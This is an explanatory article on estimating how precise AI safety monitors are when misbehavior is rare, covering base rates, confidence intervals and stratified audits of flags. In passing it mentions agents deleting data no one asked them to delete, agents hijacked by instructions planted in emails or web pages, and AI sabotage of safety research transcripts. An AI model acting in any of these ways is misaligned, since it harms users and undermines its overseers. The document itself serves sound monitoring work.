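# Estimating the precision of AI monitors when misbehavior is extremely rare

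## Why a rare target makes a good monitor's flags mostly false

In AI safety, a monitor is a classifier or an AI model that scores records of AI activity and flags those that look suspicious. The record is usually a transcript of one conversation with a chatbot or one run of an agent, which is a model that carries out a task through tools such as a web browser or a command line. Some monitors look for misuse by people, such as a user asking for help breaking into a company's network. Others look for misbehavior by the model, such as deleting data that nobody asked it to delete. There are far more transcripts than people could read. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes AI judges that review millions of conversations for misaligned behavior.

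Precision is the share of a monitor's flags that are real cases. It is often low, even for a well-built monitor, mainly because nearly all AI activity is benign. A tiny error rate on benign transcripts can therefore produce more false alarms than there are real cases to find.

The people who read the flags may be the developer's employees or its customers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers, describes a monitor that checks what agents do in situations such as transfers of sensitive data. The monitor can stop a conversation and alert the team that runs the application. In ChatGPT, the reader is often the user. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* asks users to compare the monitor's findings with what they meant the agent to do.

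Low precision wastes the time of the people who review flags, and it does more damage where a flag can get someone's account banned. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans (Anthropic, 2026). These counts show the scale of enforcement but not any monitor's precision, because they cover every ground for a ban, including use from unsupported regions. False alarms can also make reviewers trust the monitor less, so someone who has just opened nineteen of them may not check the twentieth flag carefully.

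### Four outcomes and five rates

A transcript either contains the misbehavior or doesn't, and the monitor either flags it or doesn't. The reference label is the verdict of a human reviewer or a stronger model, which counts as the truth. We assume for now that it is always right. Suppose a developer has 10 million transcripts, and 1,000 of them contain the misbehavior. The monitor catches 500 of those and raises 9,500 false alarms.

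| | Monitor flags it | Monitor lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad transcript | 500 (true positives) | 500 (false negatives) | 1,000 |
| Benign transcript | 9,500 (false positives) | 9,989,500 (true negatives) | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,990,000 | 10,000,000 |

All the rates come from dividing one cell or total by another.

| Rate | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate, or prevalence | bad transcripts ÷ all transcripts | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |
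| Recall, or true positive rate | flagged bad transcripts ÷ all bad transcripts | 50% |
| False positive rate | flagged benign transcripts ÷ all benign transcripts | about 0.095% |
| Flag rate | all flags ÷ all transcripts | 0.1% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | flagged bad transcripts ÷ all flags | 5% |

People can easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are false, because both have the same numerator of 9,500 false alarms. Dividing by the 9,999,000 benign transcripts gives a false positive rate of 0.095%, while dividing by the 10,000 flags shows that 95% of flags are false. A developer could truthfully say that the monitor doesn't flag 99.9% of benign transcripts, even though reviewers would find no misbehavior in 19 out of 20 flagged ones.

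If misbehavior becomes rarer and the monitor stays the same, precision falls. At a base rate of one in a million, 10 million transcripts contain 10 bad ones, and a monitor with 50% recall catches 5. The amount of benign traffic has hardly changed, so the monitor still produces about 9,500 false alarms. Only 5 of its roughly 9,500 flags are correct, a precision of about 0.05%. The flag rate, however, falls only from 0.1% to 0.095%, so a team that tracked only the number of flags per day would probably not notice that real cases had become a hundred times rarer.

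### Bayes' rule in odds form

The general relation takes a few lines. Write N for the number of transcripts, π for the base rate, t for recall and f for the false positive rate. The monitor raises N × π × t real flags and N × (1 − π) × f false ones. Divide the first by the second, and N cancels:

**real flags ÷ false flags = [π ÷ (1 − π)] × [t ÷ f]**

The left side is the odds that a flag is real. The right side is the base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio of recall to false positive rate, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio of a flag. In the running example, the base-rate odds are 1 to 9,999 and the likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.00095, or about 526, so the odds that a flag is real are 1 to 19. Precision equals these odds divided by one plus the odds, which gives 5% again.

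Because N drops out, more traffic lowers precision only when the number of real cases doesn't grow in proportion. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) distinguishes a constant base rate from a fixed number of targets in a growing population. With a constant base rate, flags are trustworthy if the false positive rate stays below a fixed fraction of recall, whatever the population size. With a fixed number of targets, that fraction shrinks as the population grows.

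For half of all flags to be real, the odds must equal 1, so the false positive rate must be t × π ÷ (1 − π). The table shows this rate for a recall of 50%, alongside the precision of the example's monitor if its false positive rate stays at 0.095%.

| Base rate | Precision of the example's monitor | False positive rate needed for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 84% | 0.5% (1 in 200) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 35% | 0.05% (1 in 2,000) |
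| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 0.005% (1 in 20,000) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5% | 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.05% | 0.00005% (1 in 2 million) |

When the base rate falls tenfold, the false positive rate must also fall about tenfold to keep precision the same. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks across 100,000 interactions. If the defence also wrongly stops 1% of benign interactions, its precision is 47.6% when attacks are 1% of the total and 8.3% when they are 0.1%. At the lower attack rate, cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% brings precision back to 47.4%.

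Better recall cannot raise precision as much as fewer false alarms can. If the example's monitor caught all 1,000 bad transcripts but still had 9,500 false alarms, its precision would rise only to 9.5%. Cutting false alarms tenfold without changing recall would increase precision to about 34%.

A developer can measure precision directly by reading some of the flags, and usually does not know the base rate that the odds form requires. The odds form is most useful for judging test results, because test sets contain far more bad cases than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors that look for compromised or anomalous agents, such as those obeying instructions an attacker planted in an email or web page. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples.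 One detector they trained themselves had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen benign session 87.9% of the time. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but precision does. With attacks at 2% of sessions, the detector's precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 4. At the running example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, that ratio would leave one real case in roughly 2,500 flags.

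Human auditors' flags would also be mostly false if sabotage were rare. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), people who audited records of AI research flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 benign ones, counting an assignment as flagged if the auditor put the probability of sabotage at 50% or higher. If 1% of assignments contained sabotage, 1.6% of such flags would be correct. This calculation assumes that auditors would behave the same way if they knew sabotage was rare, which the study does not predict.

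Even a base rate that sounds low can make a monitor look far more precise than it would be if misbehavior were extremely rare. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can foresee an agent's unethical action, uses a base rate of 8%. That figure is the share of malicious queries in real chatbot traffic, used because no rate for the models' own misbehavior was available. At 8%, a monitor with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate has a precision of 44%. This base rate is 800 times the one in the running example, where the same monitor would have a precision of about 0.09%.

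### The argument's origin in computer security

Psychologists call the tendency to ignore how common something is when judging the evidence for it the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies the idea to software that watches computer systems for break-ins. Its example is a small site with a few tens of workstations, one security officer and a million log records a day. With two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, the base rate is 2 in 100,000 records.

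In Axelsson's example, a system logs 1,000,000 records a day, and 20 of them come from 2 intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering recall to 70% only reduces that share to 58%, so Axelsson called false alarms the limiting factor. If every ten records are grouped into one event, there are 100,000 events a day, and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 produces 100 false alarms daily. At most 2 in 102 alarms would then be real, and Axelsson wrote that by that point "no one will care less when the alarm goes off."

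He compared his requirement with published test results. Several detectors had false positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close to meeting it. He also doubted that the problem would ease with time, because faster computers produce more logs and intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same pace.

Axelsson's arithmetic is not in dispute, but the standard he measured detectors against is less well supported. He thought a security officer would tolerate at most about half of all alarms being false, and considered even that generous. He based this on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run such experiments in computer security. He also acknowledged that his base rate was an assumption.

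### When low precision is worth having

Even with a precision of 5%, a monitor greatly reduces the reading needed to find misbehavior. In the example, a reviewer would read 20 flagged transcripts for each bad one, compared with 10,000 if the transcripts were chosen at random. If each review takes five minutes, finding a case takes 100 minutes with the monitor and more than 800 hours without it. Catching an attempt to steal a hospital's records is well worth 100 minutes. At a base rate of one in a million, reviewers would spend about 158 hours reading flags for each case found, and it is less obvious whether that is worthwhile.

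Reviewing a flag is worthwhile when precision exceeds the cost of one review divided by the value of catching one case. If catching a case is worth a thousand times the cost of a review, the break-even precision is 0.1%. The example's monitor is well above that threshold when the rate of misbehavior is 1 in 10,000, but below it when the rate is 1 in 1,000,000.

This calculation assumes that reviewers recognize a real case when they see one, which Axelsson's worry about trust gives reason to doubt. He expected an officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring all of them, even with time to investigate each one. If reviewers overlook half of the real cases, they do twice as much review for each case they find.

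How an operator responds to a flag matters as much as how they interpret it. In the example, if each flag fell on a different account, banning every flagged account would punish 19 innocent users for each guilty one. In a case from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, a phone call to confirm a large transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. Some users of OpenAI's agents can read the findings and let a paused chat continue, so a false alarm delays them by a few minutes. Through the company's programming interface, a stopped conversation cannot resume, so the same mistake may ruin a whole task. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is expensive, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes waiting-time policies, a set of rules for responding to signals.

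Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) argue in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* that review capacity, rather than a target for precision, determines how many false alarms a developer accepts. In practice, developers often set the score threshold so that their reviewers can handle the number of flags. Because nearly all flags in deployment are false positives, limiting the flag rate is almost the same as limiting the false positive rate.

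A developer can also pass the first monitor's flags to a slower second monitor that uses more compute, and show people only what both flag. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes such cascades, in which a low-compute probe that reads a model's internal activity screens traffic for a language-model classifier. Each stage multiplies the odds that a flag is correct by its own likelihood ratio, so a second stage with a ratio of 20 would raise the example's precision from 5% to about 51%. But Noumi, Nowshin and colleagues (2026) show in *Agentic Security* that the gain disappears when the two stages make the same errors.

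### What counts as one case

All of these figures depend on the unit being counted. Axelsson treated ten log records as one event and assumed that an intrusion affected all ten, so his base rate was the same for records and for events. If each intrusion had affected only one record, the base rate would have been 2 in a million records but still 2 in 100,000 events.

AI monitors raise the same problem because many score each step of a transcript separately. AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that Abbasi and colleagues tested, flags a whole session if it flags any step. Suppose such a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of benign steps, and its errors are independent. It would then flag about 4.9% of benign 50-step sessions. The 0.1% rate is accurate for steps, but reporting it alone would badly mislead someone who has to review sessions.

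Counting flagged accounts instead of flagged transcripts can raise or lower precision. Suppose the example's 10 million transcripts come from a million accounts, and 50 of those accounts produced the 1,000 bad transcripts, 20 each. If the monitor catches half of each account's bad transcripts, it flags all 50 accounts, so recall per account is 100%. Only 500 of its 10,000 flags are correct, so precision per transcript is 5%. Precision per account depends on how the 9,500 false alarms are distributed. If they fall on 9,500 different people, 50 of 9,550 flagged accounts are guilty, a precision of 0.5%. If they fall on 95 security researchers whose legitimate work looks like hacking, 100 alarms each, 50 of 145 flagged accounts are guilty, a precision of 34%.

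## Reading a random sample of the flags

The most direct way to estimate precision is to draw a random sample of flags, have reviewers label each one as real or false, and report the share that are real. Suppose the developer in the running example draws 60 of its 10,000 flags and 3 are real. The estimated precision is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. At five minutes per flag, the review takes five hours.

That estimate happens to equal the true precision, but a different sample of 60 flags might have produced a very different estimate. About 19% of such samples would contain at most one real case, giving an estimate below 2%. About 8% would contain six or more, giving an estimate of at least 10%.

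### Why the base rate drops out

Every randomly drawn flag has the same chance of being real, and that chance is the monitor's precision. The number of real cases among n flags therefore follows a binomial distribution, the same one that describes heads in n tosses of a biased coin. If p is the precision, the standard error of the estimate is

**√[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]**

The base rate does not appear in this formula. Three real cases in 60 flags support the same conclusion about precision whether the misbehavior occurs in 1 transcript in 100 or 1 in a million. A lower base rate makes the estimate harder only because it usually lowers precision.

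This advantage disappears if reviewers sample from all traffic instead of from the flags. *Precision/Recall on Imbalanced Test Data* (Shang, Langlois and colleagues, 2023) gives a mock example based on the classifiers that sort Yahoo Mail. Editors label 5,000 random emails, of which the classifier has flagged only 160, so the precision estimate of 86.3% has a margin of error of 5.3 percentage points. In the running example, where the flag rate is 0.1%, reviewers would have to read about 60,000 random transcripts to find 60 flags.

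### How many flags to read

The number of flags to label depends on whether the target is an absolute or a relative error. Tripathi, Jagannathan and Dhamodharaswamy use absolute error in *Estimating Precisions for Multiple Binary Classifiers Under Limited Samples*. They calculate that 1,068 labels are enough for a margin of 3 percentage points at any precision, and 385 if precision is at least 90%. By symmetry, 385 are also enough if precision is at most 10%. But a margin of 3 points is of little use when precision is 1%, because an estimate that rough could not distinguish a monitor with one real case in 25 flags from one with almost none.

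For rare events, McGrath and Burke (2021), in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, recommend setting the margin as a fraction of the proportion itself. With a relative margin of ε and 95% confidence, the required number of labels is

**n = 1.96² × (1 − p) ÷ (ε² × p)**

| Precision | Labels for ±50% | Labels for ±20% | Real cases expected at ±20% | Reading time at ±20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
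| 50% | 15 | 96 | 48 | 8 hours |
| 10% | 140 | 860 | 86 | 72 hours |
| 5% | 290 | 1,800 | 91 | 150 hours |
| 1% | 1,500 | 9,500 | 95 | 790 hours |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 | 96 | 8,000 hours |

When precision is low, the relative error of the estimate is roughly 1.96 divided by the square root of the number of real cases in the sample. A relative error of about 20% therefore requires about 100 real cases. If 1 flag in 100 is real, finding that many requires labeling about 10,000 flags.

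The formula requires a guess at the precision, which is the quantity the team wants to learn. McGrath and Burke suggest using earlier data or expert judgment to get at least the order of magnitude right. A small pilot sample can also provide a rough estimate.

A developer with several monitors can label fewer flags by reusing labels where the monitors' flags overlap, provided it adds fresh flags from outside the overlap in the right proportion. In simulations by Tripathi and colleagues, this cut the labels needed for an additional classifier by 33% on average. A developer also needs fewer labels for a given precision when the sample is a large share of all the flags, because the standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of flags read and N is the total. Reading 1,800 of the example's 10,000 flags makes the error about 9% smaller.

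If reviewers read every flag in a batch, they know that batch's precision exactly, apart from labelling errors, but they may still know little about the monitor's usual precision. At a base rate of one in a million, the example's roughly 9,500 flags contain about 5 real cases, and that number could easily have been 2 or 9 by chance.

### Four confidence intervals

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that should capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples. The procedure's coverage is the actual percentage of samples in which it does so. Four procedures are common for proportions. In the formulas below, x is the number of real cases among n labelled flags, p̂ is x ÷ n, and z is 1.96.

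The Wald interval is the textbook one, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

**p̂ ± z × √[p̂(1 − p̂) ÷ n]**

Computing the standard error from the observed proportion is unreliable when real cases are few, because a sample that happens to contain too few of them gives both a precision estimate that is too low and a margin of error that is too small.

The Wilson interval instead tests every possible precision, using the standard error which that precision would imply, and keeps those that fit the observed count:

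**{p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²]} ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If the sample contains x real cases, the lower end of the interval is the precision at which x or more would turn up 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the precision at which x or fewer would turn up 2.5% of the time.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian, so it combines the data with a prior, a distribution describing which values were plausible beforehand. It runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters x + ½ and n − x + ½. When x is zero, the lower end is set to zero.

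The table gives all four intervals for 3 real cases in 60 flags. The last column gives each procedure's exact coverage for samples of 60 flags when the true precision is 5%.

| Interval | 3 real cases in 60 flags | Coverage at a true precision of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.5% to 10.5% | 80.6% |
| Wilson | 1.7% to 13.7% | 97.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 1.0% to 13.9% | 99.0% |
| Jeffreys | 1.4% to 12.7% | 92.4% |

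The Wald interval includes negative values, which are impossible for a precision, but its low coverage is a more serious fault. It excludes the true precision in nearly one sample in five, mostly when the sample contains one real case or none. The other three intervals lead to the same practical conclusion, that between about 1 in 100 and 1 in 7 flags are real.

A larger sample does not reliably improve the Wald interval's coverage. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that, for a true proportion of 0.5%, coverage is 94.5% with 591 observations but 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one case, for which the interval's upper end is about 2.96 ÷ n. At n = 592, that end falls just below 0.5%, so the interval from any such sample excludes the true proportion.

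Brown and colleagues called the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" because its coverage is never below 95% and is often well above it. They recommended the Wilson or Jeffreys interval for samples of up to 40. For larger samples, they found both comparable with the Agresti-Coull interval, a simpler approximation to Wilson's. Using it amounts to adding two real and two false cases to the sample before applying the Wald formula.

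Wilson's interval can miss the true value too often when a monitor's precision is very low. If a sample of n flags contains one real case, the interval's lower end is about 0.18 ÷ n, or 0.3% for 60 flags. If the true precision is just below that, the interval misses it whenever the sample contains any real cases, and Brown and colleagues put its coverage there at only 83.8%. Their correction reduces the lower end for a single case to 0.051 ÷ n, or 0.085% for 60 flags. The Jeffreys interval has a similar dip in coverage because its upper end is too low when the sample contains no real cases.

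McGrath and Burke are less critical of the Wald interval. They found that all four intervals they compared, including Wald, Wilson and Clopper-Pearson, performed similarly when the sample was large enough for a relative margin of error of 50% or better. A sample must be expected to contain about 15 real cases to meet that condition, and many audits of flags will not reach that number. When they used 600 observations for a proportion of 1 in 1,000, the Wald interval's coverage was 45.2%, because more than half of such samples contain no cases.

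Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found similar results for AI evaluations. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals covered the true score 92.5% of the time. They drew the true scores evenly from 0 to 100%, so this average includes many scores near the middle, where Wald intervals work better. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times, also gave intervals that were too narrow. They recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one.

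For a simple random sample of flags, Wilson's interval is a sensible default, and Clopper-Pearson suits a team that must guarantee at least 95% coverage. Both formulas need adjusting if some flags were more likely to be selected than others, and neither accounts for reviewers' mistakes.

### When none of the flags is real

With no real cases in the sample, the Wald interval runs from zero to zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A better bound comes from asking how high precision could be before such a result became surprising. If precision is p, the chance that all n flags are false is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* sets this chance equal to 5% and solves for p:

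**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n**

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. For 60 flags, it gives a one-sided upper bound of 5%, compared with an exact value of 4.9%. The two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval reaches 6.0% because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end.

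A team that finds no real cases in 60 flags can conclude that precision is probably below 5%, but not that the monitor is useless. In the previous section's example, reviewing flags was worthwhile at any precision above 0.1%. To show that precision is below that level, reviewers would have to read about 3,000 flags without finding a real case, and they would have to be able to recognize one. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a zero count to ask how thorough the search was as well as how many patients it covered.

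The upper bound is also a poor best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk. But an older agent caused such reactions in only 0.15% of patients. With a prior centred on that figure, the estimated risk was 0.022% and the upper bound 0.11%. However, someone has to defend the prior. Even priors meant to express ignorance gave bounds from near zero to 1.8% for these data.

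Using a cautious bound in a further calculation can also produce a misleading answer. In one screening program, a newborn girl was the first baby to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. If the false positive rate equals the rule-of-three bound of 3 in 13,000, the chance that she had the disorder is just under 2%. With a best estimate of 1 in 14,000 for the false positive rate, the chance is 5.3%. The cautious false positive rate therefore gives a less cautious estimate of her risk. Similarly, a developer who calculated a monitor's precision from an upper bound on its false positive rate would get a less cautious estimate of the chance that a flag is real misbehavior.

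### Many flags from one user or agent

One user, or one agent stuck in a loop, can produce hundreds of flags, and those flags will tend to have the same label. Suppose one person's agent produced 400 of the 500 real flags in the running example. A random sample would still estimate the batch's precision of 5% correctly, because every flag had the same chance of selection. But without that person, precision would have been 100 in 9,600, or about 1%. The confidence interval describes this batch of flags and is much too narrow for the monitor's performance in general.

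Clustering also affects the estimate for the batch itself if reviewers choose accounts at random and then read several flags from each. If they read m flags per account, and the labels of two flags from the same account have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

The effective sample size is the number of labels divided by the design effect. Suppose reviewers read 10 flags from each of 60 accounts and find 30 real cases among the 600. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 600 flags carry about as much information as 109 independent ones. The Wilson interval widens from 3.5%–7.0% to 2.2%–10.8%.

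Reviewers rarely know ρ, but they can estimate its effect from the labels. Bowyer and colleagues describe a clustered standard error, which adds a term for every pair of observations in the same cluster. The term is positive when both observations lie on the same side of the average. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing language models, cites earlier work in which clustered standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. A threefold increase means a design effect of nine. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small samples, even the clustered formula gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that represented the clusters had the right coverage.

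A simple safeguard is to report how many different accounts the real cases came from, because 30 real cases from 28 accounts are much better evidence about the monitor than 30 from two accounts.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Suppose a team wants to show that precision is at least 10% when it is really 5%. If it reads 100 flags and calculates precision only at the end, it has about a 3% chance of seeing 10 or more real cases. If it checks after every 20 flags and stops as soon as the observed precision reaches 10%, it has about a 32% chance of reaching that target within 100 flags. Most of that chance comes from the first check, where two real cases are enough.

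Fixing the sample size in advance removes the problem. A team that wants to check its results as it labels can use a confidence sequence, which gives a new interval after each label. With 95% probability, all of the intervals contain the true value, so the team can stop whenever it likes. *On the optimality of coin-betting for mean estimation* (2024) traces the idea back at least to Darling and Robbins in 1967.

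One way to construct the interval, from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020), uses imaginary bets. For each candidate precision, a bettor starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next flag will be real, at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one dollar into 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the bettor reaches 20 dollars, the team rules out that candidate. The interval contains the candidates that remain.

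Being able to stop at any time makes the interval wider. If the bettor spreads the first dollar evenly over all possible precisions, 3 real cases in 60 flags give an interval of 0.3% to 20.0%, compared with Wilson's 1.7% to 13.7%. Better betting strategies can narrow it. *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022) gives an efficient method for yes-or-no data such as these labels. *Learning to Bet for Horizon-Aware Anytime-Valid Testing* (2026) handles a hard limit on the number of observations, which is the usual situation for a team with a labelling budget, whereas earlier methods assumed unlimited data.

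### Choosing the threshold on the same labels

If a team uses the same labels to choose a score threshold and to estimate precision at that threshold, the estimate tends to be too high, because the choice favors settings whose samples happened to contain more real cases. For example, if reviewers label 60 flags in each of ten score bands and true precision is 5% in every band, there is a 56% chance that at least one band's sample will contain six or more real cases. A team that picked the best band would then report a precision of 10% or higher, although new samples from that band would average 5%.

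The cleanest remedy is to choose the threshold with one set of labels and measure precision with another. If labels are too scarce to split, the team can widen the intervals to allow for the number of options it compared. With ten options, it would use 99.5% intervals instead of 95%, and Wilson's interval for 3 in 60 would become 1.1% to 19.3%. The same problem arises when a team compares several prompts or models for the monitor and reports only the best result.

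### Reading only the highest-scored flags

Reviewers who want to find misbehavior quickly will start with the highest-scoring flags. Suppose the top 1,000 flags in the running example contain 300 of the 500 real cases. Reviewers who stop there will measure a precision of 30%, but the other 9,000 flags have a precision of about 2.2%, and the precision across all 10,000 is 5%.

The team can report 30% as the precision of the top 1,000 flags, but multiplying it by all 10,000 flags to claim 3,000 real cases is misleading. The team can keep its efficient reading order and still get a fair estimate by setting aside a small random sample of all flags, as long as reviewers finish that sample even if most of it looks dull.

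### Questions that flags alone cannot answer

A sample of flags contains no information about the cases the monitor missed. In the running example, the monitor missed 500 of 1,000 cases, but reviewers would see the same mix of flags if it had missed 50,000. Shang and colleagues therefore also sample unflagged emails when they estimate recall.

The sample cannot provide an estimate of precision at a lower threshold, because nobody has labelled the transcripts that the change would add to the flags. It can provide one at a higher threshold, since the labelled flags above that threshold are a random sample of the flags that would remain. There may be few of them, however. If only 12 of the 60 labelled flags score high enough, the new estimate would be based on 12 labels.

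Finally, the interval applies only to the period the flags came from. If the misbehavior becomes ten times rarer next month, the example's precision will drop from 5% to about 0.5%. Shang and colleagues suggest checking deployed classifiers every two weeks or every month. Each check takes more labelling time, and Tripathi and colleagues point out that labelling also reduces privacy, since people have to read users' data.

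## Stratified audits of flagged and unflagged traffic

If 1,000 of the running example's 10,000 flags have high scores and 9,000 have low ones, a random sample of 500 flags will include about 450 low-scored ones, which are unlikely to be real cases. A stratified audit divides the transcripts into groups called strata and samples each one separately. The strata are usually bands of monitor scores, because every transcript has a score and real cases should be more common where it is high. The auditor can then choose how many transcripts to label in each band. The same method also applies to unflagged traffic.

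### Weighting each band by its size

Suppose reviewers read 250 flags from each band. They find 80 real cases among the high-scored flags and 5 among the low-scored ones, so estimated precision is 32% in the high band and 2% in the low band. To get the precision of all the flags, multiply each band's figure by its share of the flags and add the results:

**(0.1 × 32%) + (0.9 × 2%) = 5%**

Pooling the labels without weights would give 85 real cases in 500, or 17%. That is more than three times too high, because high-scored flags make up half of the sample but only a tenth of all flags.

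The same calculation works with counts. Each high-scored flag in the sample stands for 4 flags (1,000 ÷ 250) and each low-scored one stands for 36 (9,000 ÷ 250), which are their sampling weights. The 80 real cases among the high-scored flags therefore stand for 320, and the 5 among the low-scored flags stand for 180, which makes 500 real cases in 10,000 flags.

In general, write Wₖ for band k's share of the flags, nₖ for the number of labels in it, and pₖ for its precision. The stratified estimate and its variance are

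**p̂ = sum of Wₖ × p̂ₖ**

**variance = sum of Wₖ² × pₖ(1 − pₖ) ÷ nₖ**

The estimate is right on average as long as reviewers choose cases at random within each band, even if the scores are not accurate probabilities. In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) grouped language models' answers by stated confidence. Their estimates of the models' accuracy showed almost no bias, although several models were far too confident.

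In the example, the standard error is 0.85 percentage points, compared with 0.97 for a simple random sample of 500 flags. About 88% of the variance comes from the low-scored band, where the estimate depends on only five real cases. The Wilson interval for that band runs from 0.9% to 4.6%, which corresponds to 77 to 414 real flags.

With so few cases, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the overall estimate (3.3% to 6.7%) is unreliable. A better interval combines the bands' Wilson intervals. For the upper end, we multiply the distance from each band's estimate to its upper Wilson limit by the band's share of the flags, then take the square root of the sum of the squared results. Adding this to the overall estimate gives 7.4%. The same calculation with the lower limits, subtracting instead of adding at the end, gives 3.8%.

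### Dividing the labels between the bands

Proportional allocation gives each band the same share of the labels as it has of the flags. Neyman allocation, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, minimizes the variance for a fixed number of labels. It makes nₖ proportional to

**Wₖ × √[pₖ(1 − pₖ)]**

A band therefore gets more labels if it is large or if its flags are a mix of true and false positives. The table compares ways to allocate 500 labels, assuming that the bands' true precisions are 32% and 2%.

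| Allocation | High-scored flags read | Low-scored flags read | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50 | about 450 | 0.97 points |
| Proportional | 50 | 450 | 0.89 points |
| Equal | 250 | 250 | 0.85 points |
| Neyman | 135 | 365 | 0.77 points |

A simple random sample would need about 800 labels to match Neyman allocation with 500.

Proportional allocation is the safe choice because, when the bands are large, its variance is never higher than that of a simple random sample (Kumar and Raj, 2016, *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*). The gain depends on how much precision differs between the bands, and there is no gain if they all have the same precision.

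Equal allocation has no such guarantee, and the evidence on it is mixed. Kumar and Raj measured how many labels it took to estimate a text classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point. Random sampling needed 284, proportional allocation 218 and equal allocation 118. But on another dataset, equal allocation was worse than random sampling for most ways of dividing the data into bands. In an experiment by Choi and colleagues with 200 labels, the typical error was 4.56 points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional and 2.41 with Neyman. Most of the answers fell into a few bands, so equal allocation wasted labels on the sparse ones. Equal allocation works well when the small bands contain much of the uncertainty, as the high-scored flags do in the running example.

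Neyman allocation requires each band's precision, which the audit is meant to estimate. Auditors usually label a small pilot sample first and use its results in the formula. But when real cases are rare, the pilot can miss them. With 20 low-scored flags in the pilot, there is a 67% chance that none is real. If none is, the band's estimated variance is zero, and the formula assigns every remaining label to the high-scored band. The final estimate would then be about 3.2% instead of 5%, and its standard error would leave out the low-scored band's uncertainty.

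Morikawa, Pervin and Kim (2026), in *TS-Neyman*, compared ways of allocating labels in simulations with five bands, where between 2% and 35% of a model's answers were wrong. A pilot followed by a single Neyman allocation had 4 to 38 times the squared error of the ideal allocation. A rule that recalculated the variances after every label and always followed them had up to 79 times the ideal error, while equal allocation had at most 1.5 times. Their method draws a plausible variance for each band at random, so a band whose early labels make its variance look too low still gets more labels. Its error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. They also advise setting a minimum number of labels for each band.

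When Kumar and Raj had few labels in total, a pilot of 10 labels per band worked better than one of 5, but one of 20 was much worse because it left too few labels to allocate. Updating the allocation after each small batch reduced the variance by a further 5% to 18%. *Online Stratified Sampling* (Bennett and Carvalho, 2010) develops a similar step-by-step method for estimating the precision of classifiers on web-scale data. Tripathi and colleagues report that this method needed 20% fewer labels on average than the alternatives.

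Auditors can also guess the variances without a pilot. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes a method that estimates each band's uncertainty from an AI judge's labels before people have read anything. With a fixed allocation, a bad guess wastes labels but does not bias the estimate. Auditors who keep changing the allocation as labels arrive can use the confidence sequences from the previous section. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) applies confidence sequences to such audits and notes that the choice of what to sample affects their efficiency but not their validity.

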